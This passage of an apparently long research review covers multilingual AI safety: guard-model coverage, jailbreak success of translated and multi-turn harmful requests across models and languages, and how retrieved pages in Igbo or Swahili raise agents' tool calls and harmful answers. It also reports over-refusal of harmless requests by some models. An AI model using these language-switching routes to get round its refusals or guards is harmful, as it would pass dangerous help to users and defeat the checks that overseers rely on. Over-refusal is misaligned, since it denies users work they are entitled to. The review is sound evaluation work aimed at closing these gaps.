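| English | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 93.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
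| Hindi | 82.3% | 95.1% | 97.8% | 84.8% | 99.0% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 83.4% | 91.8% | 69.3% | 97.0% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 78.2% | 90.8% | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Lao | 27.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 14.9% | 99.0% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 60.1% | 73.5% | 18.5% | 85.5% |

Across the four lower-resource languages, the smallest models recovered 10.0% to 48.4% of the goals, and the larger models recovered 60.1% to 94.7%. Poor translations explain little of the smallest models' low rates. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest quality checks, the smallest models' rate rose from 10.0% to 14.2%.

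The last two columns approximate a real pairing of guard and browsing model, because Llama Guard 3 8B is Llama 3.1 8B with further training as a guard. An operator who put Llama Guard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a guard whose base model understands a smaller share of requests than Gemini does, by 19 percentage points in Swahili and 84 in Lao. The comparison is rough because the further training may have changed what the guard understands, and a guard doesn't have to summarise a text to classify it.

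The probe tested requests, not pages. A request states its goal in a sentence or two, while a page may require the model to follow quantities, conditions and the order of steps, which is harder. But a page also repeats its key terms, gives more context and often has names and formulas in Latin script, which should help. The study's main experiment did use translated pages, but it scored how harmful the answers were. Those scores don't isolate how well a model understood the page, because it can answer an English request partly from its own knowledge. The closed models date from 2025, so the probe probably understates what current models can do.

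### What recent models get out of a foreign-language page

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, came much closer to the situation of a browsing agent. They took 150 articles from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which human translators produce in a very wide range of languages, and gave them to five recent models in 18 languages. Questions and answers stayed in English, so only the language of the article changed. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer.

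On questions that required inference or synthesis, the models averaged 0.456 with English articles and 0.395 with Portuguese ones. Some of that difference is probably due to wording, because a model with the English article can reuse the phrases that the reference answer came from. Portuguese is therefore the fairer baseline for judging comprehension. In a smaller test on 36 of the questions, da Silva and Eicher also compared four of the models' scores with and without the article:

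| Article language | Score compared with Portuguese | Gain from having the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | +0.061 | 0.147 |
| Swahili | +0.016 | 0.090 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 0.087 |
| Aymara | −0.048 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | −0.059 | 0.016 |
| Fon | −0.043 | 0.006 |

Swahili articles helped the models answer questions about as much as Portuguese ones did, but articles in Fon, a language of Benin, barely helped. These gains are based on few questions and have no confidence intervals, but Fon, Aymara and Quechua were also among the hardest languages in the main test and in a separate test on another set of texts.

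Two features of the study limit what it shows about hazardous pages. Religious writing makes up much of the available text in many low-resource languages, so models may read it better than technical prose. The gap between English and the other languages was also much larger for questions about a literal detail (0.242) than for questions about a text's purpose (0.044). Differences in wording may explain part of this, but a person following technical instructions needs the details.

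Skorobogat and colleagues did include technical text. They had models translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English, then counted how many kept their meaning largely intact. On the African chain (Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic), Gemini 3 Flash succeeded with 78.5% of texts, Gemma 4 31B with 60.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 1.5%. On a South American chain that included Quechua and Guarani, even Gemini 3 Flash succeeded with only 40.0%.

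These rates understate reading ability because the model also has to write in each language, and an error in any of the five translations can make the final result wrong. If each translation on the African chain had the same, independent chance of success, Gemini 3 Flash's rate would mean that chance was about 95% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Twenty of the texts were abstracts of scientific or technical papers. Skorobogat and colleagues don't give separate results for these abstracts on each chain, but Qwen3.5-397B succeeded with 88.1% of them over all eight chains. It must therefore have succeeded at least 52% of the time on the African and South American chains, even if it was perfect on the other six. Its rate for all kinds of text on those two chains was only 28%, so this model handled technical prose much better than the other texts.

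Informal language is harder for models to understand. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested comprehension of abusive Bengali slang and its English equivalents. On the Bengali items, gpt-oss-120b passed 79%, compared with 96% in English. Qwen3.7-Flash passed about 91% in Bengali and 100% in English. Technical pages contain little slang, so they should be easier for both the browsing model and its guard.

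The best evidence on whole documents may be the search experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which low-resource languages reduced an agent's performance only slightly once it had the right documents. Nobody appears to have tested the strongest current models on original technical pages in a low-resource language.

### Shared failures or a widening gap

Guards and the models they protect may fail in the same languages, which would limit the harm from missed pages. Alternatively, the models may improve faster than the guards, so that they can use a growing share of the pages the guards miss.

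The probe offers some support for shared failure. When the 27–31 billion parameter models recovered a request's goal, they labelled it harmful 80.7% of the time in English, 80.9% in Igbo and 82.7% in Swahili. These similar rates suggest that weak recognition of harm in Igbo and Swahili comes largely from weak comprehension. Models from different developers also struggle with the same languages. In da Silva and Eicher's second set of texts, the rankings of languages by three models correlated at 0.88 or higher.

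A guard may recognise hazards in text that it can't fully understand. The smallest models in the probe recovered only 10% of the Igbo goals but labelled 33% of the requests harmful. The probe contained no harmless requests, so some of those labels may be guesses. Better evidence comes from gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, a guard that OpenAI made from GPT-OSS-120B. The base model nearly always failed on the African translation chain, yet the guard scored an F1 of 81.5 on *UbuntuGuard*'s conversations in African languages.

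The evidence that a model may understand a page its guard misreads is strongest in languages such as Swahili, Lao and Igbo, where large models do far better than small ones. In Shin and Hwang's check, Qwen3Guard agreed with human annotators on only 70% of Swahili responses, while da Silva and Eicher's readers did as well with Swahili articles as with Portuguese ones.

One comparison suggests that the gap between what the browsing model and its guard understand may be growing. Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the models behind Qwen3Guard, succeeded with 0.5% of texts on the African chain, while its successor, Qwen3.5-397B, succeeded with 41.0%. An operator who upgraded the browsing model but kept the same guard would have widened the gap. A guard built from the newer models might close part of the gap, but no study has tracked guards and browsing models together over time.

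How much shared failure helps depends on how good the reader is. If m is the share of hazardous pages that the guard misses and u the share that the reader understands, then the share that is both missed and understood is at least m + u − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of m and u. For a guard that misses 60% of pages:

| Pages the reader understands | Missed and understood, greatest overlap in failures | Missed and understood, least overlap |
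| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 95% | 55% | 60% |

A model that reads a language well can use nearly all the pages its guard misses, even if those include every page the model fails to understand. An operator whose model reads Swahili well should therefore assume that it understands almost any Swahili page the guard misses. A model that reads a language poorly can use few of the missed pages, however much its failures overlap with the guard's. Poor comprehension probably still offers some protection in Fon or Quechua, but a model that reads them better could remove it without any change to the guard.

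## What jailbreak studies in low-resource languages show

A reader model that understands a hazardous page can still decline to use it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. Jailbreak studies try to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, and studies in other languages test how far that training carries over. In the simplest design, researchers translate a harmful request, send it to a model that has no tools or documents, and check whether the answer is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer.

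These studies test how the model that writes the answer responds to a request, usually a sentence or two long. They don't measure whether a guard recognises a hazardous page. Most studies also count a response as harmless if the model misunderstands the request or produces nonsense, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate don't necessarily add up to one.

### Translated requests in 2023 and 2026

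In 2023, GPT-4 complied with under 1% of 520 harmful requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages, according to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. The 79% includes every request that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four languages, so it measures how often someone would succeed by trying each language in turn. The rates were lower in each language alone, at 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests and 18% of the Guarani ones. About two thirds of its responses in those two languages neither complied nor refused, often because they were nonsense or merely translated the request.

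Simply translating harmful prompts into a low-resource language works much less well as a jailbreak on newer models. In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave harmful responses to 83% of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tried a subset of the same prompts on seven later commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, with rates of 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu. The subset had 47 prompts, so those rates amount to about six and eight harmful responses.

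A far larger test came in October 2026 from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They produced many variants of 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, about 174,000 in all, together with harmless requests of the same form. Another language model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the responses. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates:

| Model | English, original wording | English variants | Translated variants | Harmless requests refused |
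| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

Olmo has the highest rate in translation, but it would rank among the safest of these models if tested only in English. Llama has the highest rate in English and a lower one in translation. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since translation raises the rate for one of the two 70-billion-parameter models and lowers it for the other.

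GPT-OSS-20B's rate is low partly because it refuses nearly a third of requests labeled harmless. That figure may overstate the problem, because safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of those labels. GPT-OSS-20B also belongs to the same model family as the judge, which could bias its score. Qwen3.5-27B is better evidence that a model can refuse consistently across languages without refusing everything.

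Averages over 60 languages hide a good deal here too. These are the attack success rates in some of them, with Olmo's refusals of harmless requests in the last column:

| Language | Qwen3.5 | GPT-OSS | Llama | Olmo | Harmless requests Olmo refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| French | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 13.1% |
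| Greek | 0.3% | 0.3% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Hausa | 0.8% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.7% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Zulu | 1.2% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 15.2% | 0.8% |

Llama gives unsafe responses less often in the translated languages, on average, than in English, but twice as often in Yoruba as in English. Even the two safest models give unsafe responses several times more often in Zulu than in English, though their rates stay low.

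Olmo refuses about one in nine harmless requests in English and French but almost none in Greek or Hausa, where it also answers far more harmful requests. It therefore seems to refuse fewer requests of both kinds in Greek and Hausa, perhaps because its refusal training had little effect in those languages. Greek has plenty of text, so this can happen outside low-resource languages. Olmo answers relatively few harmful requests in Amharic, but that may just be because it often can't understand them.

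More training can close much of the gap. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several smaller models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. The multilingual attack success rate fell from 15.9% to 1.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.5% to 4.3% for Olmo-3-7B. In 16 languages absent from the training data, rates were at most 1.2 percentage points higher than in the trained ones. But Olmo's rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, and was still 19.8% after a second round of training.

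### Ten languages with human judges

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to override the model's instructions. Human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable. The published results label the models A and B without identifying which is which.

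On average, 85.1% of model A's responses and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin also scored below English, but in the privacy category English scored below other languages. Results were weakest for attempts to override instructions, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

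These figures are hard to compare with attack success rates because some prompts were harmless, and a model could give an acceptable response because it misunderstood the prompt. One model misread a French prompt designed to make it break its instructions, and annotators accepted the irrelevant answer. In Farsi, models sometimes answered a more innocent question than the one in the prompt. Both models were old when the results were published, and none of the categories covers chemical or biological harm.

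### The benchmark for West African languages

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports a much larger drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

Three features of the test probably exaggerate the drop or make it uncertain. The English requests were blunt, while the others used fictional, historical or cultural framing, so the wording changed along with the language. The software detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would count a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The test also used only 14 requests per language. The Igala refusal rate, about five out of 14, has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 61%, and the Yoruba rate, about eight out of 14, has one of about 33% to 79%, so the order of the four languages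 means very little.

Poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the same model understood most of the harmful Igbo requests in Nawal and colleagues' comprehension probe. But the benchmark can't show how much of the rest comes from the language rather than the framing or the refusal detector.

### Does the model recognise harm and fail to refuse?

A model that answers a harmful request in Hausa may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have represented the harm internally without refusing. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked inside models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for evidence of which happens. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then wrote second versions adapted to local culture.

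The method starts from earlier findings that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. For English, the researchers averaged the activity on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. Call the resulting list of numbers e, and the same difference in another language t. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is:

retained share = (t · e) / (e · e) × 100%

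The dot product t · e is large when the two differences point the same way. A share of 100% means that harmful requests in the other language move the model as far along the English direction as harmful English requests do. Zero means no movement along it, and a negative share means movement the opposite way. The results for the literal translations, in one of the middle layers, were:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
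| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the signal. Native speakers who read the outputs also found Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful meaning, but that this doesn't trigger a refusal. They point out that the vector t was almost the same for the literal and the culturally adapted requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction). They also cite a case where Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so it must have understood at least that one.

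The table supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. A low retained share shows that harmful requests don't produce the English refusal signal, but a model that failed to understand them would have a low share too. The similarity between the two versions is weak evidence of understanding, because both differences use the same harmless requests as their baseline. Anything else that sets the harmful requests apart, such as topic or style, would also make the two differences similar. The models often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced corrupted Amharic script, which suggests that they failed to understand the requests at least sometimes.

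It is also unclear how well the retained share predicts behaviour. The models' average probability of starting one of a set of standard refusal phrases was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages, yet Hausa had some of the weakest retained shares. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say that confirming the explanation would require changing the internal activity and seeing how refusals change.

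Larger models may fail in a different way. When the 27–31 billion parameter models in the comprehension probe understood a request, they recognised harm about as well in Igbo and Swahili as in English. However, a model that labels a request as harmful when instructed to won't necessarily refuse it unprompted.

### Why the results disagree

The age of the models explains much of the difference between 79% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2026. But recent models range from 0.4% to 13.7% on the same translated requests, so the year of release is a poor substitute for testing the model. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026.

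The number of attempts matters at least as much. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of translated variants, but a user who tried all of the roughly 870 variants of each request would have got at least one harmful answer for 42% of the requests that the model refused in their original wording. If each variant had an independent 0.4% chance of success, that share would have been 97%, so the successes must cluster on particular requests.

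Conversations with several turns also give much higher rates than single requests. Marx and Dunaiski used 55 conversations that people had written to lead a model towards a harmful answer by stages. With automatic translation, they got the average rates in the second column below. They then had people correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies:

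| Language | Automatic | With people | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

In this study, models were mostly safer in the low-resource languages than in English, the reverse of the usual finding. This is partly because the conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English.

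Marx and Dunaiski give another explanation, that bad translation makes attacks fail. They found that attack success correlated strongly with translation quality (r = 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the quality measure), and that the models gave more irrelevant or garbled responses in Zulu and Xhosa. They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages.

Their experiment with people supports this less than it seems to. Human involvement raised the English attack success rate by 15.3 points. English needed no translation, so most of that gain presumably came from people adapting to the replies. The gain was about five points larger in Afrikaans and smaller in Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. Better translation may still have helped in those languages, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of better conversation. It does show that a low attack success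 rate in Xhosa can't be taken as a sign of strong safeguards.

Whether a model does better or worse in translation than in English can depend on the kind of request. Gemma-4-31B did slightly better in translation on the plain HarmBench requests. On a second set of requests, almost all of which used role-play or other deceptive framing, its rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation.

Local detail changes which jailbreak requests succeed. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two models in twelve languages, comparing requests that named local groups, events or institutions with otherwise identical generic ones. The success rates were about equal, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either form succeeded in both. A test that uses only translated English requests will therefore miss some failures, whatever its average success rate.

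Finally, the judge may be unreliable in the languages being tested. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models rejudge a sample of responses from versions of Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On harmful requests, the original judge's agreement with Llama Guard 4, measured by kappa, was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in low-resource languages. Its agreement with Llama-3.3-70B was 0.59 in English and 0.42 in low-resource languages. For the original version of Apertus-8B, the three judges also disagreed on whether translation made HarmBench requests more dangerous. The original judge's labels showed a rise of 4.1 percentage points over English, Llama-3.3-70B's a rise of 3.5, and Llama Guard 4's a fall of 1.6.

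Vij and colleagues found that their automatic judge disagreed with human raters on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the judge rated a response as safe because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful help, which makes a model look safer than it is. The judge also missed Farsi refusals that came after the first sentence, which makes a model look less willing to refuse. Because both errors occur, an operator can't correct a published rate by simply raising or lowering it.

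### What this means for retrieved pages

Safety training generalises unevenly across languages, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to browsing agents. Olmo's results show that a model can refuse almost perfectly in English but fail often in Greek or Bengali, and Qwen's show that this gap isn't inevitable. Operators should therefore test their own reader model in the languages it will read, including some that aren't low-resource.

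The size of the rates in these studies doesn't carry over to browsing agents. One reason is that a model answering a direct request must already know the harmful information, while a browsing agent can get it from a page. Suppose a hypothetical model understands all harmful requests in Igbo, refuses 40% of them, and knows enough to give real help with 20% of the rest. It would give harmful help with 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%, of the requests. If a page supplied the missing information and the model refused just as often, the figure could reach 60%.

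The rate could also be far lower when the low-resource language is on a web page rather than in the user's request. If a user writes in English and the agent finds the answer on an Igbo page, the model can refuse based on the English request, so its ability to refuse in Igbo might matter little. But if the English request looks innocent, the only sign of danger is on the page, and a study of openly harmful requests provides almost no evidence of how the model will react to it.

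An operator also cannot infer a guard's miss rate from any of these rates. Qwen3.5-27B's 0.4% on translated requests is no reason to expect that Qwen3Guard, from the same developer, would catch a hazardous page in Yoruba.

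## Testing the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately

A retrieved page can weaken a model's refusals even when everything is in English. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues gave harmful requests to eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, first without a page. They then repeated the requests with the address of a page on the same subject, which the model fetched with a tool. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without retrieval to 47.1% with it.

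How the model gets the page accounts for some of the rise. The mean score was 1.80 without a page, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched it. The mean was 2.44 when the model fetched the page on a harmless instruction and saw the harmful request only in the next turn. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has already acted on it by fetching something.

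Even pages that warned or argued against the request raised the mean score from 1.80 to 2.25. Pages that directly provided what the request asked for raised it to 2.91, and with pages on unrelated subjects it was 1.72. Warning pages raised the score in seven of the eight models, and the effect was statistically reliable in five. The effect was much smaller in most of the closed models tested: under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

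A warning page contains little harmful detail, so most of the harmful detail in an answer must come from the model. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote one after fetching a page on how building staff should respond to such threats. Nawal and colleagues found that when two Qwen models gave more harmful answers after retrieval, about 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers did not occur in the page. A harmful answer after retrieval therefore doesn't prove that the model used the page.

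### Changing one language at a time

In ordinary use, when a user writes in Swahili, the agent may search differently, find other pages and answer in Swahili, and any of these changes could make the answer more or less harmful. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, published in October 2026, Nawal and colleagues separated these effects. They paired each of 296 harmful requests with one page from HarmURLBench that directly provides the requested content. The user's message included the page's address, and the tool always returned a stored copy, so differences in search queries, rankings or the choice of source could not affect the results.

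They made three comparisons:

| What they varied | Request | Page | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request language | English or one of six other languages | English | Model's choice |
| Page language | English | English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili | Model's choice |
| Answer language | English | Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili | English or the page's language, as instructed |

The other two request languages were Lao and Haitian Creole. Of the ten models, four were small and open (3–14 billion parameters), two were larger and open (27–31 billion), and four were closed: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All ten had instructions to consider whether a request was appropriate and safe before fetching anything.

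The study measured a tool-call rate, which depends on a decision the model makes before it sees the page. It also measured a harm rate, which is the share of harmful answers among those that followed a tool call and received a usable score.

Multiplying the rate of tool calls by the rate of harmful answers after a call gives the share of all requests that led to a harmful answer through retrieval. GPT-4.1, for example, called the tool for 46.3% of the English requests and gave harmful answers to 46.7% of those, or 21.6% of all English requests. In Igbo the two rates were 88.5% and 69.8%, which gives 61.8% of all requests.

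Of the 6,868 responses in which a model didn't call the tool, only 138 (2.0%) were harmful. The main exception was Gemma-4-31B in Igbo, where 24.5% were harmful.

### Models fetch more for harmful requests in other languages

The average tool-call rate for harmful requests rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other six languages. The size of the rise depended on the model and the language:

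| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Larger open | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Closed | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |

All ten models called the tool more often in each of the four lower-resource languages than in English. Only Claude Sonnet 4 called it less often in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

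To check whether models simply use tools more readily when the request isn't in English, Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful request with a harmless one to summarise the same page. The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of the harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the gap between the two kinds of request narrowed from 56.5 to 22.0 percentage points. The gap was 41.0 points in Swahili and just over 50 in Chinese and Hindi. For the small open models, it fell from 35.5 points in English to 1.4 in Igbo, so they hardly distinguished between harmless and harmful requests there.

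A tool-call check can also do little when the request looks innocent. With the harmless requests, the pages were just as hazardous, and the models nearly always fetched them in every language tested.

Copyright requests distort the averages because they make up 80 of the 296 requests, and models fetched the page for 88.2% of them even in English. Without them, the closed models' tool-call rate was 24.9% in English, 26.6% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.2% in the lower-resource languages. The small rise in Chinese and Hindi nearly disappears, but the large rise in the lower-resource languages remains. For the 42 requests about chemical or biological harm, the average tool-call rate across all ten models rose from 27.9% in English to between 45.5% (Swahili) and 58.3% (Haitian Creole).

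Supplying the page's address probably raises all of these rates. In a separate test, the four closed models were told to consult the web but given no address. They called the tool for 14.9% of harmful requests in English, 23.9% in Hindi and 57.9% in Igbo. Excluding copyright requests, the English rate was 1.6%. The test recorded whether and where the models tried to browse, but did not score their answers.

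### Does the language cause the rise, or the translation?

A translated request may sound milder than the original, and a model might then fetch the page because of the wording rather than the language. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that three automatic judges accepted as faithful, the average rise across ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points. With a different translator, the closed models' rise in Igbo fell from 34.2 to 29.7 points, and their rise in Hindi from 4.3 to 1.0.

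They also translated the requests back into English before the closed models saw them. The models then had no foreign language to deal with, so any rise that remained must come from changes in wording. These are the rises over the original English requests, in percentage points:

| Language | Request in that language | Request translated back into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 5.0 | 6.5 |
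| Hindi | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| Igbo | 34.2 | 10.9 |

Wording could explain most or all of the small rise in Chinese and Hindi, but only about a third of the rise in Igbo and less than a quarter in Swahili. These shares may be too high, because the second translation can soften a request further.

Igbo, Swahili and Haitian Creole all use the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the main cause of these results. A mismatch between a non-English request and English instructions can't be the main cause either, because translating the closed models' instructions and tool description into the request language raised their tool-call rates by another 5.8 to 12.1 points.

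Poor comprehension probably explains much of the small models' behaviour. They seemed to fetch by default, calling the tool for more than nine in ten Igbo requests although they had understood few of them in the comprehension probe. The closed models understood most requests in both Igbo and Swahili, so most of their extra tool calls are harder to attribute to poor comprehension.

### Harm after a translated request

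The closed models' harm rate also rose, from 46.5% for requests in English to 67.2% for those in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% for those in the lower-resource languages. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose the most, from 21.4% in English to 76.5% in Igbo.

These rates cover different sets of requests, because a model fetches pages in Igbo for requests that it would have stopped in English. Nawal and colleagues therefore reexamined only the requests for which each model had called the tool in English. For these, the closed models' harm rate was 45.2% in English and 66.0% to 83.9% in the other languages, so a different mix of requests doesn't explain the rise.

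With both stages combined, 17.7% of the English requests ended in a harmful answer from a closed model after retrieval. In the other languages, the share ranged from 28.2% in Hindi to 55.3% in Igbo.

### Translating only the page

The page-language comparison is the closest to the situation of an English-speaking user whose agent lands on a Swahili page. The request stayed in English, and only the stored page changed. The average harm rates were:

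| Page language | Small open models | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| Chinese | 60.3% | 43.2% |
| Hindi | 62.4% | 47.9% |
| Igbo | 61.7% | 39.7% |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 42.9% |

There is no consistent rise. Across the four languages, the average change was −0.9 points for the small open models and −3.1 for the closed ones. The two larger open models ran with different length limits on English and translated pages, so their results don't isolate the effect of language.

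The comparison could still have missed a small effect. Each closed-model figure is based on roughly 450 answers, and if the English and translated runs were independent samples, a difference of up to about six points in one language could be due to chance. Because both runs used the same requests, the comparison is somewhat more precise than that.

The mix of harmless answers changed more than the harm rate did. With English pages, 49.1% of the closed models' answers were refusals. With translated pages, 43.2% were refusals, and in another 9.0% the model declined by citing the page's language. If the models really had trouble reading the page, a model that reads the language better would not have this reason to decline. If all of those answers had been harmful, the closed models' pooled harm rate with translated pages would have been 51.7% instead of 42.7%, above the 45.2% for English pages.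 Translating the page may therefore raise the harm rate in newer models.

Nawal and colleagues also didn't run a guard on the translated pages, so this result shows only that translation didn't make these models more likely to help, not whether guards catch the pages. If a guard misses more pages in Swahili than in English, more harm can still get through. For example, suppose an agent fetches 100 hazardous pages in each language, and the guard misses 50 of the English ones and 70 of the Swahili ones. At the closed models' harm rates, the agent would give about 23 harmful answers from the English pages and 30 from the Swahili pages, even though the reader model is slightly less likely to misuse a Swahili page.

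The translated pages were probably still usable. More than 40% of the closed models' answers were harmful, and only 1.8% were too vague, mistaken or garbled to be useful. But every request was openly harmful, so a model could have filled in details from its own knowledge, as the open models did with warning pages. A cleaner test would use facts the model doesn't know and compare answers with and without the page, as da Silva and Eicher did for harmless articles.

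For harmless requests, the study measured only tool calls and gives no harm rates for the answers, so it doesn't show what a model does with a hazardous Swahili page when the English request looks innocent.

### Requiring the answer in the page's language

When the request was in English, the closed models nearly always answered in English, whatever the language of the page. To separate reading a language from writing in it, Nawal and colleagues kept the English request and the translated page and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. The model received this instruction before it decided whether to call the tool, so the researchers compared only cases in which the same model fetched the page and answered under both instructions.

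In 1,448 such pairs from the closed models, the harm rate rose from 50.3% with English answers to 57.4% with answers in the page's language. Nearly all of the rise was in Chinese and Hindi:

| Page and answer language | Harm rate, English answer | Harm rate, answer in page language | Change, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% | +12.3 (9.2 to 15.5) |
| Igbo and Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.1) |

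The average for Igbo and Swahili combines results that differed between models. GPT-4.1's harm rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, and without that model the average for the two languages would have risen by 9.2 points.

Less frequent refusals explain part of the rise in harmful answers. Of the 183 answers across all four languages that changed from harmless in English to harmful in the page's language, 95 had been refusals. In Chinese and Hindi, the closed models refused about 36% of the time when answering in English and 27% when answering in the page's language. But in Igbo and Swahili, the models refused more often in the page's language, with rates rising from about 31% in English to 39% in Igbo and 48% in Swahili.

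How well the scoring model handled these languages had little effect on the closed models' result. When the researchers translated the non-English answers into English and had GPT-4o score them again, the rise was from 50.3% to 56.3%.

An operator whose users read and write English will seldom see this effect. It matters more for a product that answers in a fixed language or lets users choose one.

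### Refusing is different from failing

As in jailbreak studies, a harmless score can reflect a useless answer instead of a refusal. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort a large sample of the harmless answers into four groups:

- In a refusal, the model rejects the task or offers a safe alternative.
- In a language deflection, it declines because of the language of the page or the answer.
- In a failure, it produces an answer that is generic, mistaken or incoherent.
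- A borderline answer contains some harmful help, despite its harmless score.

For the request-language comparison, they then estimated how all the answers divided. Borderline answers make up the remainder of each row, and deflections count as failures:

| Models | Request language | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open | English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% |
| Small open | Chinese and Hindi | 58.4% | 26.4% | 14.7% |
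| Small open | Lower-resource | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
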